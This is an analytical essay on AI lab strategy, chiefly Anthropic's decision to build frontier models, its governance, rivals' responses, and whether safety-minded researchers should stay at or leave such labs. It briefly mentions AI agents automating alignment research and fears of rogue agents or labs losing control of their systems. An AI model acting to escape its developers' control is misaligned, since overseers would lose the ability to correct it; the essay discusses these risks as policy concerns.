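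Experiments show that AI agents can do some safety research very well. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude worked on getting a strong model to learn well from a weaker teacher, as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher and 1 if it did as well as it would have when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and cost about $18,000, but their best method brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model. This research overlaps with capability work, where getting strong performance out of poor training data is also valuable.

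The August study came closer to real use. On seven faults for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours, though the agents could revise their ideas and the researchers couldn't. Claude Sonnet 5 then spent about 60 hours training an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging evidence that a weaker model can help align a stronger one. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that researchers already knew how to measure. They warn that some failures may appear only over days of work, so safety could improve more slowly than capability.

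*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) explains why success on measurable faults may not carry over to other safety work. Running safety experiments takes nearly the same skills as running capability experiments, so AI agents will learn to do both at about the same time. Deciding what to measure, and what "aligned" should mean, is conceptual work with no quick way to check the answer. If agents speed up only the experiments, the conceptual work limits how much faster the whole field can go, as Amdahl's law implies. Nobody knows how large the conceptual share is, but it is probably larger in safety research than in capability research.

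We can't yet tell how large the gap is between the pace of capability and safety research. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic covers only capability. Anthropic's proposed measures track how much research AI does, how well people oversee it and where the compute goes, but not how fast safety research advances.

Cotton-Barratt concludes that safety researchers shouldn't hurry to automate experiments, which labs will do anyway, and should work on better measures for the agents to aim at. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls for more benchmarks of safety research itself, so that labs try as deliberately to improve their models at safety research as at capability research. Training models to do well on these benchmarks would probably also improve their general research skills. A lab could reduce this problem by giving safety researchers a new model before anyone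 else. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, which would give safety teams a head start if they could use the model during that time.

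## Can a company warn about AI and build it at the frontier?

Anthropic's founders thought that safety researchers needed to study the most capable models, so they started a company to build them. The company's argument for building these models while warning about AI has four premises.

| Premise | Can anyone test it? |
|---|---|
| Someone will build powerful AI even if Anthropic doesn't | Partly, by seeing how soon other labs match its advances |
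| A builder's care changes how dangerous the AI is | Yes for today's models, but not yet for superintelligence |
| A leading company can pull rivals towards safer practice | Partly, from what rivals copied, when and why |
| Safety research needs frontier models | Yes, by trying methods from small models on large ones |

In January 2026, Anthropic published the document that guides Claude's behaviour, in which it repeated the claim that powerful AI is coming anyway and concluded that safety-focused developers should stay at the frontier (Business Today, 2026). Altman had made a similar argument about Google in 2015. But the claim is only about whether someone will build powerful AI, not how soon. If Anthropic's work makes powerful AI arrive a year early, Anthropic is still responsible for that lost year, even if other labs would have built it later.

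Anthropic argued in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that safety research needs frontier models because some dangerous behaviour might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only with a capable model. The training method that Anthropic's AI agents found on small models supports this, since it did not significantly improve a production model. But researchers could get access to frontier models without starting a company to train them, as METR's evaluators did at Anthropic. Anthropic answered that safety also needs an organisation that can quickly put new methods into real systems.

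### How the race to the top should work

Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean that a company adopts a responsible practice and its rivals copy it because they would lose something by refusing. He doesn't mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Such copying could happen in four ways.

He describes hiring in the most detail. He says that after a few recruits tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. 虎嗅网's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026) counts 44 people who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and nine who moved the other way. But Anthropic's shares were also soaring, so we can't credit its safety practices with all of these moves.

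Customers can have a similar effect. Businesses provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and a bank that gets better security from one AI supplier can demand it from the others. But the bank has less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. Published methods help because rivals can use a safeguard without paying for the research. Legislators can also require a practice more easily once a successful company has shown that it is affordable.

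All four work best for practices that are easy to adopt. When Anthropic removed its pledge to halt, Kaplan said that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", Futurism reported. A company can consistently believe that rivals would copy a program that blocks dangerous requests but would not copy a halt. If so, however, the race to the top does little to slow AI development.

Amodei admits that although the strategy works better for the leading company, being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. The case for leading therefore depends on whether the extra influence from being first outweighs the extra acceleration.

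Gan's model of racing labs gives a rough idea of how much influence would be enough. Let *R*ₙ be the probability of catastrophe with *n* racing labs. A new lab that joins them lowers the total risk only if its good example cuts the danger by a fraction *a*, where

$$a > 1 - \frac{R_n}{R_{n+1}}$$

Going from two labs to three raises the risk from 53% to 75%, so the third lab's example would have to cut the danger by at least 29% to offset that increase. A fourth lab's example would have to cut it by only 7%. The 29% figure is the closer comparison for Anthropic, which joined a race that OpenAI and DeepMind had already started. The required cut would be much smaller if the danger came mostly from whichever lab was in front.

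### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Anthropic used to be more reluctant to lead. In an early podcast interview, its leaders said it shouldn't be "racing ahead" of other organisations, though it needed models reasonably close to the best. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it generally kept its capability research private because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had used the first Claude for safety research and began to release it only when the gap to the best public models had become smaller, but it did not promise to stay behind.

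A month later, TechCrunch reported on a presentation Anthropic had prepared for investors. In it, the company predicted that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone else to catch up. An investor would naturally have concluded that Anthropic meant to be one of them.

People recall hearing something different in private. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away believing that Anthropic had a policy of not meaningfully advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen spoke with Amodei in October 2022 and remembered a plan to train leading models for research but release only second-best ones. A researcher who later joined Anthropic remembered something vaguer, that the company would think carefully about each release and advance capabilities for the sake of safety work.

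These memories are weak evidence of anyone's exact words. Branwen also described his own conversation after learning what Moskovitz had said. Still, Amodei probably gave both men the impression that there was a limit.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it beat its rivals on most of the usual tests. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was first on a widely used index of model intelligence, according to 元变量's *Anthropic最大的风险，是阿莫代伊“德不配位”* (2026), a critical profile of Amodei on the Chinese site ifeng. Leading the field conflicts with the limit that Moskovitz and Branwen remember. It breaks no published promise, but Anthropic did the opposite in 2022, when it waited for others to catch up. A company may have good reasons to change its strategy, but some people invested or took jobs because of the old one, so it matters whether Anthropic told them at the time.

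### Have rivals followed?

Safety frameworks are the clearest case of rivals following Anthropic. OpenAI's came out three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind's eight months after. But the British government had asked leading labs for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence.

Rivals followed Anthropic's products at least as quickly as its frameworks. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, in February 2025. OpenAI released a similar tool in April and Google did in June. Both might have done so anyway, since they had worked on AI for programming for years. They might also have adopted the frameworks without Anthropic's example.

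If Amodei is right that a leader has more influence, rivals should copy Anthropic's safety practices faster now than in 2023, when it was behind. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and less than three weeks later the White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. That was fast, but a president and six companies signed the accord, and we don't know whose idea it was.

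Anthropic's six-week training delay is a better test of the theory, because it was a sacrifice that no government had requested. The theory would look much stronger if OpenAI or Google delayed one of its own training runs in the next few months and cited Anthropic's example as a reason.

### What Anthropic gave up and what it added

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) includes two of his examples, that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months and that it turned away companies under Chinese control. Anthropic also lost a $200 million Pentagon contract because it wouldn't let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

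These were real sacrifices, though the contract was worth less than 1% of the $33 billion Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026. The government threatened to list the company as a supply-chain risk, which could have cost it far more. Holding back Mythos cost Anthropic revenue but didn't necessarily slow capability work, because a company's own researchers can use a model before its customers can.

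Other evidence also points to acceleration. Several of Anthropic's founders worked out the scaling laws and led the training of GPT-3 while still at OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue was only $41 million in 2023, and it has since completed a record stock-market listing. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that the company has committed to $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts all of its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

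Some of this spending would have happened without Anthropic. Investors would have given some of the money to other labs, and while chips are scarce, some of those that Anthropic buys would otherwise have gone to its rivals. But large orders also persuade suppliers to expand. If even a tenth of the $800 billion would not have been spent otherwise, Anthropic has added $80 billion to the industry's spending on computing. The company's good influence is harder to measure, because nobody can observe a disaster that a copied safeguard prevented.

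### Who could make the company lose money?

The software designer Andy Matuschak found the 2023 essay unpersuasive because it didn't discuss anyone's incentives. He thought Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, so the company needed to explain why they wouldn't give in.

Anthropic's main answer is its ownership structure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. In 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company's success (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). When Anthropic went public, it gave its seven founders a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

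In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. It also made an agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. On safety questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and a safety committee can stop a release.

| Who | What they could do at a loss to the company | Main limit |
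|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | Continue a delay that shareholders oppose | They lose the controlling vote if fewer than three of them remain |
| Anthropic's trust | Replace three of the seven directors | It needs the founders' cooperation to choose a fourth |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Stop a release | Its members come from the foundation's own board |
| Attorneys general | Enforce the 2025 agreement with OpenAI | OpenAI can ask them to change it |

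Anthropic's trust has less power than its formal right to elect a majority of the board suggests. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that the seventh director, who could break a tie, also needs approval from a committee that the founders will probably control. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks its members make it look like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. They include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of a national security think tank.

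Ordinary shareholders can't do much to defend the trust either. To enforce its terms in court, they need to hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year, according to Sharma (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. At the listing price, that stake would be worth tens of billions of dollars. The trust does have one direct check on releases. Both it and the board must approve any release that Anthropic justifies mainly by arguing that other companies' AI already creates most of the risk.

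The founders, in contrast, are very well protected from the stock market. Public shareholders can't outvote them, and Olson (2026) complains in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way* that the company wants Wall Street's money without giving investors much say. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which they can do without losing control. But Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. So the market would have the most influence when the founders were divided.

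Anthropic could probably afford to use this freedom for a short delay. Sharma suggests that boards work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, so it spent about $15 billion. Mowshowitz estimates that it had $131 billion on hand before the listing. Even if customers paid nothing for 90 days, the delay would use up only about 11% of that money, and in practice they would keep paying for older models. A delay of several years would be much harder to afford, because Anthropic's compute commitments are about six times its cash.

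Legal power also doesn't help much if employees won't accept how the board uses it. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full authority over the company when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had accused him of a lack of candour rather than objecting to a particular safety measure, but Anthropic's trustees would face the same problem if they ordered a costly halt and the staff, whose wealth is mostly in shares, disagreed.

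Investors could also press for changes to the rules. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify their agreement if it got in the way of listing at a good price. So far, OpenAI has postponed its listing instead. Altman said that going public in 2026 would be unwise because the work on safety and alignment wasn't finished.

### Should the winner write the rules?

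Karpf believes Amodei means what he writes, but thinks Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he wasn't worried enough to delay going public. Karpf sees the September plan as a set of proposals that all benefit Anthropic, such as making every lab accept tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. He expects the company to revise the proposals if they ever get in its way.

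Karpf is especially doubtful about evaluators who work inside labs. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose huge fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator who works beside those employees for a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for one of those jobs. If evaluators earned as much as the staff, he thinks the money would have to come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the misleading accounts of its client, the energy company Enron.

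Anthropic has a partial reply. Amodei's November proposals would give outside testing the force of law. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR, which was not paid for its recent study at Anthropic, has publicly questioned the methods behind one of the company's risk reports. Karpf's prediction about evaluators is also easy to check by counting how many of them later take jobs at the labs they inspected.

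His wider point about who writes the rules is harder to answer. Anthropic spent almost $7 million on lobbying between the start of 2025 and mid-2026. A draft bill that leaked from the company would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than no bill. Karpf would rather see the Federal Trade Commission use its existing powers and hold AI companies liable for the harm they cause. An advantage of this approach is that it wouldn't need labs to help draft rules.

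A leading company that wants the law to require what it already does could be acting out of self-interest or trying to raise standards across the industry. Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement is a better test of Anthropic's motives. Mowshowitz says that the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it told investors it would otherwise lose to its rivals. A strict limit would therefore restrict Anthropic's own plan, though a loose one might mainly protect its lead.

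### Should such a company exist at all?

Some critics think no amount of care would be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence built with anything like present methods. If they're right, a careful lab that built one would cause the same disaster as a careless lab. It might cause it sooner, by giving talented people who worry about AI a respectable reason to help build it.

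Amodei replies that developers' choices change the odds, so it's wrong to think of AI as "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice."

In 2023, Anthropic described a pessimistic scenario in which safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem". It wrote that it should act as though this might be true until it had sufficient evidence against it, and that if it was true, the company's job would be to sound the alarm and help the world prevent dangerous AI. Amodei's 2026 essays sound an alarm, but he still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. His promise to stop if he ever concludes that AI can't be built safely would mean more if he named the experimental results that would change his mind.

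### Are the warnings exaggerated?

Other critics think Amodei is too gloomy. The heads of Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta have all criticised him directly or indirectly, according to Z Finance. They variously said that he had too much power, was too pessimistic about the risks or exaggerated the dangers of open models, which anyone can download and run. Open models compete with Claude, so Anthropic would benefit from restrictions on them. Some of the critics also have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells AI chips and Microsoft and Meta sell or build rival AI.

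Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that Anthropic has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots do now, including through ordinary mistakes. Criminals have already used Claude to commit fraud and steal data from the Mexican government. These harms are easier to measure than extinction risk, so a company that neglected them would have a weak claim to be more careful than its rivals.

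Amodei has kept warning about AI even when the warnings were bad for the company's image. When a director suggested a campaign about AI's promise for drug discovery, he refused, saying that AI raised more existential questions than earlier technologies had.

If Anthropic's warnings were mainly meant to impress investors, we'd expect them to be strongest when the company was selling shares. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that its prospectus did mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies list all sorts of risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned extinction only briefly and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. A few weeks later, Amodei wrote that AI had reached the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and had to slow down.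 The difference counts against the idea that the warnings are sales talk, though it also suggests that Anthropic is less frank about the danger when it is asking for money.

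## Should a researcher who fears the technology stay or leave?

Amodei's employees can also use his argument that someone will build powerful AI anyway. A worried researcher can reason that if she quit, the lab would hire someone else, perhaps someone less careful. The strength of this reasoning depends partly on how easily the lab could replace her.

### How much does one departure slow the work?

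In Tadepalli's formula, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55. If one of a lab's 1,000 capability researchers quits instead of working there for two more years, the formula implies that the lab slows by about 0.055%, which delays its work by about ten hours over the two years. If that researcher does as much as ten average colleagues, the delay is about four days.

A successor would reduce the delay:

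| Who quits | No successor | Successor does half the work | Successor does all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average researcher | 10 hours | 5 hours | None |
| Ten times the average | 4 days | 2 days | None |

Even a perfect successor has to come from somewhere. If she comes from a rival lab, the rival slows down instead.

Suppose the star researcher's successor would do half her work, so quitting delays the lab by two days. Anthropic's latest training delay lasted at least 42 days. If staying let her raise the chance of another such delay by five percentage points, she would slow the lab by 2.1 days on average, slightly more than by quitting. An average researcher in the same position would need to raise that chance by only half a percentage point to slow the lab more by staying.

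But a resignation can influence a lab too, especially a public one. If *d* is the delay when nobody takes over the work, and ρ is the share of it that a successor would do, then a researcher who wants to slow the lab should stay only if

$$I_{\text{inside}} - I_{\text{outside}} > (1-\rho)\,d$$

where the two *I* terms are the days of delay that her influence would bring about from inside and from outside. Her influence inside counts only if her successor wouldn't have used the job in the same way. Since the right side is usually hours or days, the decision nearly always depends on where she would have more influence.

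Nobody knows how to measure a researcher's influence over decisions. Labs could estimate ρ from how long jobs stay unfilled and how much projects are delayed, but outsiders can't. It's also unclear how unequal researchers' contributions are, or whether a short delay at one lab delays anyone else. As AI agents take over more of the routine work, *d* will probably shrink for most people, and influence over decisions will matter even more.

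The calculation changes for groups. If 100 of the 1,000 researchers left together, the lab would slow down by nearly 6%, or about three weeks a year, and it would struggle to find 100 good replacements quickly. The calculation also changes for safety researchers. Their departure does the most damage when nobody replaces them, because the lab then builds at the same speed with less safety work.

### Leaving and objecting

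The two options are usually called exit (leaving an organisation) and voice (trying to change it from within), after the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Hirschman had wondered why Nigeria's state railway stayed so bad despite competition from trucks. He concluded that the customers most likely to complain had switched to trucks, so the railway lost its most useful critics, while public money made up for their fares.

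Leaving can therefore weaken internal protest, but a credible threat to leave strengthens it, because managers then risk losing staff if they ignore a complaint. In the example above, a concession to the 100 researchers would be worth making if it set the lab back by less than the three weeks a year it expected to lose. The threat is credible only if the researchers can afford to leave. Unvested shares make leaving harder to afford, and promises not to criticise the company make a departure less damaging to it.

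In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, though it dropped that promise in 2025. The OpenAI employees who threatened to leave in 2023 got Altman reinstated within five days. Both groups had a specific demand that managers could meet quickly. A company can much more easily accept a vague demand, such as "be more careful", without changing anything.

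Hirschman also considered organisations that harm everybody, such as a government fighting a disastrous war. An official who resigns still lives with the war, so he may feel he has to stay to prevent something worse. The worse things get, the stronger that feeling becomes. Hirschman had in mind American officials who disliked the Vietnam War but kept their posts. A safety researcher at a frontier lab could easily come to feel the same way, since every sign of danger is also a reason to think her work is needed.

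### The atomic bomb project

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the American atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up, and he left. He had to agree not to tell his colleagues why, so his departure could not encourage others to leave. The first bomb test took place about seven months later, and there is no sign that his absence delayed it.

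Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. In a 1985 essay, he wrote that their most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told a security hearing in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it works. AI researchers told Nathan and Hyams something similar about the pleasure of discovery.

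Objecting from inside the project didn't stop the bomb either. In July 1945 about 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition urging President Truman to limit its use, but it apparently never reached him. Scientists had more success once they could speak publicly. After the war they helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under civilian control. Rotblat spent decades organising meetings between Western and Soviet scientists, for which he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

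The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Rotblat's reason for building the bomb disappeared when Germany gave up its own bomb project, whereas AI labs' rivals are still working. He left a secret military project in wartime, while AI researchers can publish their reasons within minutes. A bomb does nothing until somebody decides to drop it, but researchers fear that an AI system might cause a disaster during development. That risk makes careful builders more valuable in AI than they were on the bomb, but it also makes taking part more dangerous.

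### Who left and what followed

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create deep learning, left Google in May 2023 at 75. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. He told *The New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it, though the word "excuse" suggests that this didn't console him much.

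After leaving Google, Hinton became a campaigner instead of joining another lab. According to Quartz, he endorsed the 2024 letter in which lab employees asked for a right to warn. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reports that he used his Nobel Prize speech to criticise companies for chasing "short-term profits" and later supported a ban on developing superintelligence. In October 2026, he and Bengio joined 400 scientists in asking for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). His departure drew much attention to AI's risks, but nine days later Google announced that it was training Gemini.

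Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI, so his exit took labour away from capability work. In his statement, which Revkin (2026) reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He was optimistic about agreements between American labs but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. He decided to leave the industry altogether, according to an AFP report published by BNN Bloomberg.

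Similar warnings had attracted much less attention than Coxon's. Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, had left in February, saying "the world is in peril" (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Lambert thinks Coxon's warning spread further because the attack on Hugging Face and AI's mathematical breakthroughs had already made outsiders take notice (*One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, 2026). Coxon had also given the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive story.

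Coxon's resignation drew the attention, but colleagues who stayed at Anthropic made it hard to dismiss him as one unhappy employee. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that two current employees publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

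Hubinger kept his job, so an Anthropic researcher can evidently say alarming things in public without leaving. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, also asked publicly whether things were moving too fast, hours before Coxon resigned. Both wrote personal posts, and employees tend to be milder when they write as a group. Fortune (2026), for example, called the wording of the July employee statement careful and slightly vague.

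Coxon's resignation prompted Joe Benton to explain why he had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced that he was joining METR. He thinks that even holding progress at today's pace could be a win, but doubts that politicians will act while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. His move is a partial exit, because METR's evaluators sometimes work inside the labs. Karpf had predicted movement in the opposite direction, from evaluators to the companies they inspect.

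David Robinson led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned in an October essay for *The Atlantic*. His main argument, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), is that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. He described his colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). If he is right, OpenAI's incentives can lead well-meaning employees to make careless decisions.

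Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* reports that Robinson joined OpenAI in 2023 sceptical of both AI's enthusiasts and its doomsayers, and came to think that he couldn't rule out a catastrophe. He now argues for regulating AI like nuclear power or aviation. The site's editor, Josh Marshall, found him more reliable than most insiders, but suspected that he had absorbed some of OpenAI's assumptions in his three years there.

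Changes in company practice are hard to trace to any of these departures. OpenAI answered Robinson by listing improvements to its security, monitoring and outside testing, but it may have been planning them already. It had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a few days before his essay came out. Amodei published his call for pacing about a week after Coxon left, but gave automated research and rogue agents as his reasons. The departures had a much clearer effect on public attention. That attention may still not lead to the policies Coxon wants, since the security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* think the recorded incidents call for tighter oversight, not panic.

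### Bengio's appeal to leave

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), Bengio addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He said he had played down colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He had assured himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a solution in time, until ChatGPT's release made him unable to keep believing this.

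Bengio gains little by admitting that he fooled himself, so his account is fairly credible. But it doesn't show that researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI are fooling themselves too. Many of them already think the danger is near, which Bengio used to deny. If they are deceiving themselves, it would have to be about how much good they do by staying.

He grants that insiders have real reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public, and he says he isn't judging those who do. But he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that the United States must beat China to self-improving AI. He also rejects each American company's belief that it has to win because only it will act morally, which can be true of at most one of them.

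Bengio also compares the present with 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control. The plan collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. That history could support his appeal, since it shows what happens when everyone waits for someone else to act, but it could also count against it, since a few scientists resigning would not have saved the plan.

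Bengio offers researchers who leave a place at LawZero, his Montreal nonprofit, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He is recruiting, so he stands to benefit if they take his advice. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, but that is small by frontier standards and would pay for only about two days of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure. A safety researcher who needs to experiment on the largest models would give up a lot by moving, while someone working on theory or small models might give up very little.

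His appeal makes most sense as a call for many people to leave at once. One capability researcher who leaves delays a lab by hours, but a tenth of the staff leaving together would delay it by weeks and might force managers to negotiate. However, a letter to people who "prioritize safety" will probably persuade safety researchers first, and their departure wouldn't slow capability work.

### The case for staying

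People inside a lab see unreleased models, failed tests and training plans months before anyone else. Benton warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. If so, employees may be the only people able to warn others in time. A researcher can resign from a company only once, and although she keeps what she knows when she leaves, it quickly goes out of date.

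Employees can also affect decisions that outsiders never hear about, such as whether a worrying test result delays a release. But their influence varies. OpenAI's Superalignment team had famous leaders and still couldn't get the compute it had been publicly promised. If the most senior people at Anthropic are the most worried, as Marks's remark suggests, and the company still moves this fast, adding another worried researcher seems unlikely to change its pace. However, the same senior people did decide to delay the next model by six weeks, and less worried leaders might not have.

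If worried researchers leave, only the unworried may remain. Suppose 400 of a lab's 1,000 researchers fear a catastrophe and half of those 400 leave. If the lab replaces them all, and only a fifth of the recruits share the fear, the share of worried researchers drops from 40% to 24%. The lab then works as fast as before but has fewer people likely to object.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Fortune (2024) names ten people who left in a wave of departures that thinned its AGI safety staff. Two years later, Coxon found that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood them well. Several of those who left had gone to Anthropic, so the field kept their work. But OpenAI has since paused training and cancelled a model over safety problems, so it could still show restraint after losing many of its most worried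 people.

The case for staying is strongest for a safety researcher who can affect training or release decisions, and weakest for a capability researcher with no say in them. A researcher who is unsure how much influence she has could write down a decision she expects to influence in the next six months, and what she'll do if she fails. If she also tells her manager, her plan becomes the kind of threat that Hirschman thought could make objections from inside an organization more effective.

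### Does fatalism explain why worried people keep building?

Interviewed for *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026), Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among his colleagues. He said they had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible. Some did this despite seeing a decent chance of everything spiralling out of control.

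The belief that leaving would achieve nothing is nearly correct for one researcher acting alone, as the ten-hour delay shows, but it is wrong for the group. If each of 1,000 researchers stays because her own departure would achieve nothing, together they keep the race going, and each can point to the others as proof that it can't be stopped. This fatalism would weaken if researchers learned how many colleagues would leave with them, which is one reason public statements by employees might matter even when the employees ask for little.

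Other insiders partly confirm Coxon's account. Benton writes that safety researchers he knows feel trapped because they think less conscientious people would take over if their companies stopped. Marks, who stayed, blames commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. But Lambert, who works outside the big labs, says their employees have a "religious energy", which doesn't sound like resignation. Coxon himself said that Anthropic's staff believe nobody else will act responsibly. That belief gives them a reason to try to win, which fatalists wouldn't have because they wouldn't think it mattered much who won.

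Coxon may also have misread his colleagues. Someone who has just quit has a reason to think that those who stay have given up, and Heath found that people often misjudge their co-workers' motives. The employees who signed the July statement evidently thought governments could still do something about the pace.

Sincere fatalism can explain why a worried researcher sees no point in leaving, but not why she does pretraining research when she could work on safety or in another industry. That choice has to be explained by pay, curiosity, loyalty to colleagues or belief in the company. One way to test how much fatalism matters would be to ask worried employees what they would do if every rival lab credibly stopped. Those who build only because the race seems unstoppable should want to stop too. There is some reason to doubt that most would, since nearly everyone at Los Alamos kept working after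 Germany was defeated.
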